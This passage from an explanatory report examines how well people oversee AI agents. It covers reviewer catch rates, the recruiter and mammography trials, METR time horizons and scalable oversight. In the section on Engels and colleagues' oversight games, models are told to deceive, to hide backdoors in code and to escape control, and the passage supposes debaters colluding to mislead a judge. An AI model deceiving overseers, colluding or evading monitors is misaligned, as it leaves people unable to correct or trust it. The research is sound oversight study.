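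Better traces have not yet raised the share of mistakes people catch. The most useful part of the new interface may be its list of assumptions, which participants liked and some wanted to edit. In Anthropic's trial, such a list would have shown analysts that they were choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar, not just accepting a technical detail. Turner similarly recommends standing instructions that tell an agent to state such choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently. Nobody has tested whether this makes analysts defer less to the agent.

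Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the agent's. Psychologists call measures like this "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that these measures can reduce overreliance on AI advice. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest asking for the user's view first, or having the agent give the strongest case for each side.

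Anthropic's trial gives some reason for doubt. Analysts who had already taken a side often abandoned it when the agent disagreed, so having an opinion wasn't enough to protect them. Writing down a decision and the reasons for it might work better than mentioning a preference in passing. A written record would also be useful when people change their minds. If an analyst chose yield per hectare at 10.00 and yield per dollar at 10.20, both the analyst and anyone reviewing the analysis could see what the agent had changed. Such a record could have shown the agent's influence on the 85% of analysts whose explanations never mentioned it.

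### Testing trained users on their own projects

A reasonable objection to most of this evidence is that people were reviewing work they didn't care about. A programmer who will have to maintain the code, or a traveller who would miss a meeting because of a booking mistake, may check more carefully. They also know things about the work that no outsider does. But they want to finish, and they may be too familiar with the project to question it.

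To test whether training and familiarity with a project help people notice an agent's mistakes, researchers could recruit programmers who already use agents and randomly assign half of them to training. Those programmers would review code with planted defects and then learn which ones they had missed. Everyone would then spend several weeks reviewing an agent's changes to their own projects and to similar projects belonging to colleagues. With participants' consent, the software would occasionally add a defect that triggers no error, and would automatically remove the defect if the programmer approved the change.

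The defects would have to be rare, perhaps one in 50 changes, so that participants saw them about as often as they might at work. Researchers would also need to count false alarms. Reliably distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 55% takes about 175 planted defects in each condition, or 350 in total. At that rate of defects, the study would need 17,500 reviews, or 175 from each of 100 programmers. In practice it would need more, because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other.

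The low catch rates from laboratory studies would be a poor guide to what a committed user can do if trained programmers caught 80% of the defects in their own projects without many more false alarms. Having a stake in the work would not be much of a safeguard if people did no better on their own code than on a colleague's. The test should also include kinds of defect that the training never covered, because if people improved only on the kinds they had been taught to look for, software could do most of that checking for them.

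## Whether oversight holds as AI systems improve

An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision, but people may also get worse at supervising it. People check less as errors become rarer. As agents become more capable, people may be unable to recognise the remaining errors even when they check carefully.

If Ines's agent has moved 50 trips without a mistake, she will probably stop reading the itineraries, though she could still spot a bad arrival time if she looked. A planted error or a well-timed warning might get her to read them again, but it wouldn't help her check her pension, because she doesn't know enough tax law.

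### What happens when errors become rarer

Suppose a person reviews 10,000 actions by an older agent, and later 10,000 by a newer one. The figures are invented:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Error rate** | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Errors made** | 100 | 10 |
| **Catch rate** | 50% | 10% |
| **Errors the person stops** | 50 | 1 |
| **Errors that get through** | 50 | 9 |

The supervisor now stops one error instead of 50, yet the number that get through falls by 82%, from 50 to 9. If every error does the same damage, the harm also falls by 82%. This is because the agent makes fewer errors. Even a supervisor who approved everything unread would now let only 10 through.

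Checking less is partly a sensible response. If a review costs $1, reviewing the older agent's actions is worthwhile when an average error costs more than $200 (1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5)). For the newer agent, an average error would have to cost more than $10,000 (1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1)). In most of what Ines's agent does, an error would cost less than that.

Harm could still rise if the remaining errors are more serious. The newer agent's nine errors do more damage than the older agent's 50 if they cost, on average, more than about 5.6 times as much (50 ÷ 9). For example, 50 errors at $100 each cost $5,000, while nine errors at $1,000 each cost $9,000.

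The newer agent's errors may well be more serious, because people give a trusted agent bigger jobs. Someone who let the older agent book $200 flights might let the newer one manage their savings. Developers also find and fix common errors sooner than unusual ones, and the unusual ones can be the hardest to correct. If the newer agent also takes ten times as many actions, 90 of its errors get through instead of nine.

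A supervisor's growing carelessness does the most harm where supervision used to work well. If the person had caught 95 of the older agent's 100 errors, only five would have got through, and the newer agent's nine would be worse. The error rate would then have to fall at least twentyfold to guarantee an improvement however careless the supervisor became, whereas it would only have to halve if the original catch rate were 50%.

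### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, uses an economic model to explain why people check an AI less as it improves. A recruiter can either accept the AI's recommendation or spend effort to find the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 and the effort costs $1. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its advice loses $2 on average, so the recruiter checks everything and is always right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting its advice loses only 50 cents on average, so the recruiter stops checking and their joint accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Joint accuracy rises again as the AI approaches perfection, so it is lowest at an intermediate level of AI quality.

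The recruiter in this example has made a reasonable choice, saving $1 at an average cost of 50 cents. The choice becomes a problem when someone else suffers the loss, such as an applicant whom the recruiter wrongly rejects.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international skills test, so each decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the remaining 32, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

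The figures below combine the averages for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions that matched the AI's advice** | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| **Right decisions** | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| **Seconds per application** | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 50% more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. This is the experiment's clearest result, and it fits the prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is better. However, recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference may be due to the weaker AI prompting extra work rather than the better one reducing effort.

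The experiment provides much less support for the claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. Recruiters using the 75% AI scored slightly higher on that scale (about 7.4 versus 7.2), but the difference is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

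Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the time and effort results. He also notes that the recruiters with the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, instead of 74%, if they had accepted every recommendation. Bad intervention was as much a problem as inattention. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time went against its advice in about 15% of cases, and doing so nearly always made the decision worse.

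The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the recruiters' catch rates, assuming the two AIs were right exactly 75% and 85% of the time.

| Per 1,000 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 250 | 150 |
| **Wrong recommendations overruled** | 237 | 78 |
| **Right recommendations overruled** | 233 | 184 |

This implies that people caught about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes and 52% of the better one's. The 95% is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. One explanation is that the weaker AI made obvious mistakes, while the better one was mostly wrong on close calls. If so, the lower catch rate reflects harder errors as well as less effort, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

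Its errors were also common by the standards of today's agents, affecting one in four or one in seven recommendations. Limited evidence from agents points the same way. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people caught a smaller share of them as a session went on. Programmers rarely fixed a silent defect when the task just before it had been correct.

A newer test shows that a better model can still make the pair more productive. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But participants could check their progress by timing the script instead of reading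 every line, a measure that Dell'Acqua's recruiters didn't have and Ines rarely has.

### When the AI is the stronger party

Attention helps only if people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This standard is demanding because a combination can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

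On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations gained when people were better than the AI, and MIT Sloan adds that they also did well at creating content. CowPilot fits this pattern, since people did better than GPT-4o on the tasks and slightly better still with its help. When the AI is stronger, the combination can do worse than the AI alone. In Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, people alone scored 72%, the better AI alone scored 85%, and the two together scored 74%.

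Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Overruling an AI improves results only if the person repairs more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the AI's error rate, H is the person's catch rate and F is their false-alarm rate. Rearranged, H ÷ F must be greater than (1 − p) ÷ p, a threshold that rises steeply as errors become rarer:

| AI's error rate | How many times higher than the false-alarm rate the catch rate must be |
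|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

By the rough estimate above, recruiters with the 85% AI had a catch rate only 2.4 times their false-alarm rate, so their interventions made things worse. Ines's catch rate of 70% is seven times her false-alarm rate of 10%. She could improve on an AI that is wrong 15% of the time, but if it were wrong only 1% of the time, she would correct 70 of every 10,000 answers and introduce errors into 990.

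This calculation applies to replacing the AI's answer with one's own. Supervisors of agents can usually ask for an explanation or a second check instead, and then a needless objection wastes a minute but doesn't discard a right answer. As agents become more accurate, it makes sense for supervisors to question them more often than they overrule them.

Average accuracy also doesn't fully measure how useful a safeguard is. If Ines's 990 needless objections cost her $1 each and one of her 70 good ones stops a $50,000 transfer to a fraudster, her supervision is well worth having.

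The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it predates today's agents. Later studies of professionals show large benefits from AI but don't overturn its conclusion. In Bono's study, security analysts found more real threats with AI, and Anthropic's analysts made far fewer serious mistakes with an agent. Both comparisons were with people working without AI, so they don't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have done alone.

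### How far agents have come

If people add most where they are stronger than AI, it matters how many such areas are left. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a "time horizon". An agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, publicly available models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

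A 27-hour time horizon also means that the agent fails half of the tasks that would take a professional 27 hours, or more than three working days. If a test can check the answer, the supervisor doesn't need to understand how the agent reached it. Otherwise, they have to judge days' worth of work themselves, and the agent may be better at that work than they are.

The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. The time horizons themselves were less stable, because they depend on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those estimates as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

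Agents have made less progress on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

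People therefore still have an advantage in some of the work that software can't check. This is encouraging for human oversight, but people can easily lose that advantage, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did when they adopted their agent's preferences.

People's advantage may not last, either. Newsroom America reports that METR's rating of the best models' test designs has risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". It also reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so people could lose their lead without anyone being sure when.

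### AI that helps people judge stronger AI

Many researchers hope to close the capability gap by having AI help the supervisor, an approach they call scalable oversight. One of its best-known forms is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which has the better case.

Debate works when a long argument comes down to a step that the judge can check. Suppose one agent says that Ines can transfer her pension without paying tax, and another says that she can't. Ines, as the judge, could not check the whole calculation. But if the second agent points to a rule about how long she must have lived in Portugal, and the first disputes it, she may only have to read that rule.

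This hope has a mathematical basis. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class contains problems far too hard for the judge to solve directly. But real debaters don't play perfectly, and a confident argument for the wrong side can sway real judges.

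Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games, with one side trying to get past the other. For each game, they gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as the system being overseen. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, in which the chance that the overseer wins depends on the difference between the two:

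chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10ˣ), where x = (system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400

| Overseer's rating in the game | Chance that the overseer wins |
|---|---|
| Equal to the system's | 50% |
| 200 points lower | 24% |
| 400 points lower | 9% |
| 800 points lower | 1% |

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their account, a model below some minimum ability can't play a game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, its rating in the game rises with general ability until it plays as well as anyone can.

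As models improve, the overseer's rating and the system's rating can rise at different rates, and this determines whether oversight gets easier or harder. If each 100 points of general ability adds 80 points to the overseer's rating but only 20 to the system's, the overseer gains 60 points relative to the system when both models improve by 100. With the rates reversed, it loses 60 points relative to the system, even though its general ability has improved just as much.

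In the debate game, two models argued over three rounds and a third judged the transcript. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while debaters gained almost nothing from greater capability. This pattern is desirable in an oversight method, since a more capable debater faces an equally capable opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth set, greater capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

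Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the system's answers about ten times out of eleven. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates for the other games, which involved finding a hidden culprit, spotting a backdoor in code and stopping an AI from escaping, were between 9.4% and 13.5%, though random play would almost never succeed in those.

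The two debate results are compatible. Debate helps more when the judge is more capable, but it does little for a judge who is far behind the debaters. A developer can replace a weak AI judge with a stronger one, but people don't improve with each new model, so Ines would have to rely on the debaters to make the dispute simple enough for her.

### Overseeing in steps

A chain of overseers might avoid a large capability gap. People would check a slightly stronger model, which would check a stronger one, and so on up to the most capable. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. However, every step must succeed for the chain to work. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 51% of the time (0.8³).

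Their model shows when the smaller gaps are worth the extra steps. In this invented example, the strongest system is 600 points ahead of the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating on either side:

| | Game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| **One step of 600 points** | 24% | 3.1% |
| **Three steps of 200 points** | 44% | 1.4% |

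In the game that favours the overseer, each of the three steps succeeds 76% of the time, so a chain is better than a direct attempt, though it still fails more often than it works. Where neither side has an advantage, each step is more likely to fail than succeed, and adding steps makes failure more likely. Chains therefore work best for tasks in which checking is much easier than cheating.

These success rates don't measure the chance of controlling a real agent. The models were told to deceive and may behave differently from a system that has learned to. The estimates for chains were calculated without running the chains, and links that share a blind spot would tend to fail together. In debate, the two sides might cooperate to mislead the judge.

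Other research gives the general pattern some support. *The Oversight Game* describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Oversight worked in some settings but failed when the capability gap was too large.

All the players in Engels and colleagues' study were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would judge the same debates. A person such as Ines might do better than a model with a similar rating, because she can phone the tax office to check a claim. She might also do worse, because she has other things to do and resisting a confident argument is tiring.

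In the tests of easier-to-read traces, ticks and crosses that could repeat the agent's own mistakes made people more confident but didn't help them catch more errors. Any helper is more likely to be useful if it consults evidence the agent didn't supply, such as the text of the tax rule, and has a reason to look for faults.

### Radiologists who found more cancers

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that AI can help people make difficult judgments about rare events. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the full results. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes the study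 as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported so far.

According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas on each scan and gave the scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Women without cancer correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
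| **Cancers that came to light after a clear screening, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. An earlier analysis, which ecancer reports, found that they also did 44% less screen reading. The difference in later cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it did.

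The published rates imply that only about seven or eight in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, yet even without AI, radiologists found nearly three-quarters of the cases. Rare errors therefore don't always lead to low catch rates. But the radiologists were specialists whose job was to look for cancer, while Ines checks her agent's work between other tasks.

The AI also assigned the riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, so they still had time for the difficult cases in a shorter workday. An agent's developer could copy this arrangement. Ines's agent might ask both her and her partner to approve a large payment, show an ordinary booking only to her, and leave file renames to an automated check.

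The trial can show that people do better with AI than without it, but not that people are still needed, because it had no group in which AI read the scans alone. If the AI alone would have found 75% of the cancers with the same false-alarm rate, the radiologists improved on its results. If it would have found 85%, they made its results worse, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

The radiologists were also looking for cancer themselves rather than checking an AI's work. They could form an independent opinion because the scan is the same whether or not AI has marked it, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work often sees only the information the agent selected. The trial doesn't establish how well its radiologists would now read scans without AI, a concern raised by the Polish colonoscopy study.

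### Measuring oversight over several generations of AI

One experiment with one model can't show whether oversight gets stronger or weaker as AI improves. Researchers would need to follow supervisors for several years and repeat the same measurements whenever a developer released a new model. They would also need to recruit new supervisors each time, because returning supervisors might have improved with practice or lost interest.

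To separate inattention from inability, the researchers could vary how often errors occur and how hard they are to recognise. They would plant errors in an agent's work, in a setting where no real harm could follow, at four combinations of frequency and difficulty:

| | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **1 action in 100** | A late flight, often | A misapplied tax rule, often |
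| **1 action in 1,000** | A late flight, rarely | A misapplied tax rule, rarely |

If people caught late flights when they were common but missed them when they were rare, attention would be the problem, and prompts or breaks might help. If they missed the tax rule whether it came up often or rarely, they would need expert help or an AI assistant.

Each combination would also need an automated check alone, a person alone, and a person with an AI assistant. The automated check would supply the comparison that the mammography trial lacked. If it caught 90% of the errors and a person working with it caught 88%, the person would add cost and make the results slightly worse. Researchers should still look at which errors each missed, since a person who caught two disastrous errors that the check missed, but missed four trivial ones that it caught, might be worth keeping.

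The conditions in which errors are rare would make the study large. At one error in 1,000 actions, planting 100 errors requires 100,000 actions, or 100 for each of 1,000 people to review. If those people caught ten of the errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. Detecting a small decline in that rate would take many more planted errors.

The results would need to include both the number of errors that got through and the harm they caused. A lower catch rate would be tolerable if total harm kept falling with each new model. But if total harm rose because people trusted agents with larger sums of money, that would be a reason to limit what an agent may do, even if each action had become safer.

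Researchers can plant only errors they understand, so a test with planted errors, however large, leaves out the kinds that nobody yet knows how to recognise. Cancer screening programmes deal with a similar problem by counting the cases that appear after a clear result. Companies could do the same for agents by checking how a random sample of approved actions turned out months or years later. For Ines's pension, the follow-up might have to last until she retires.
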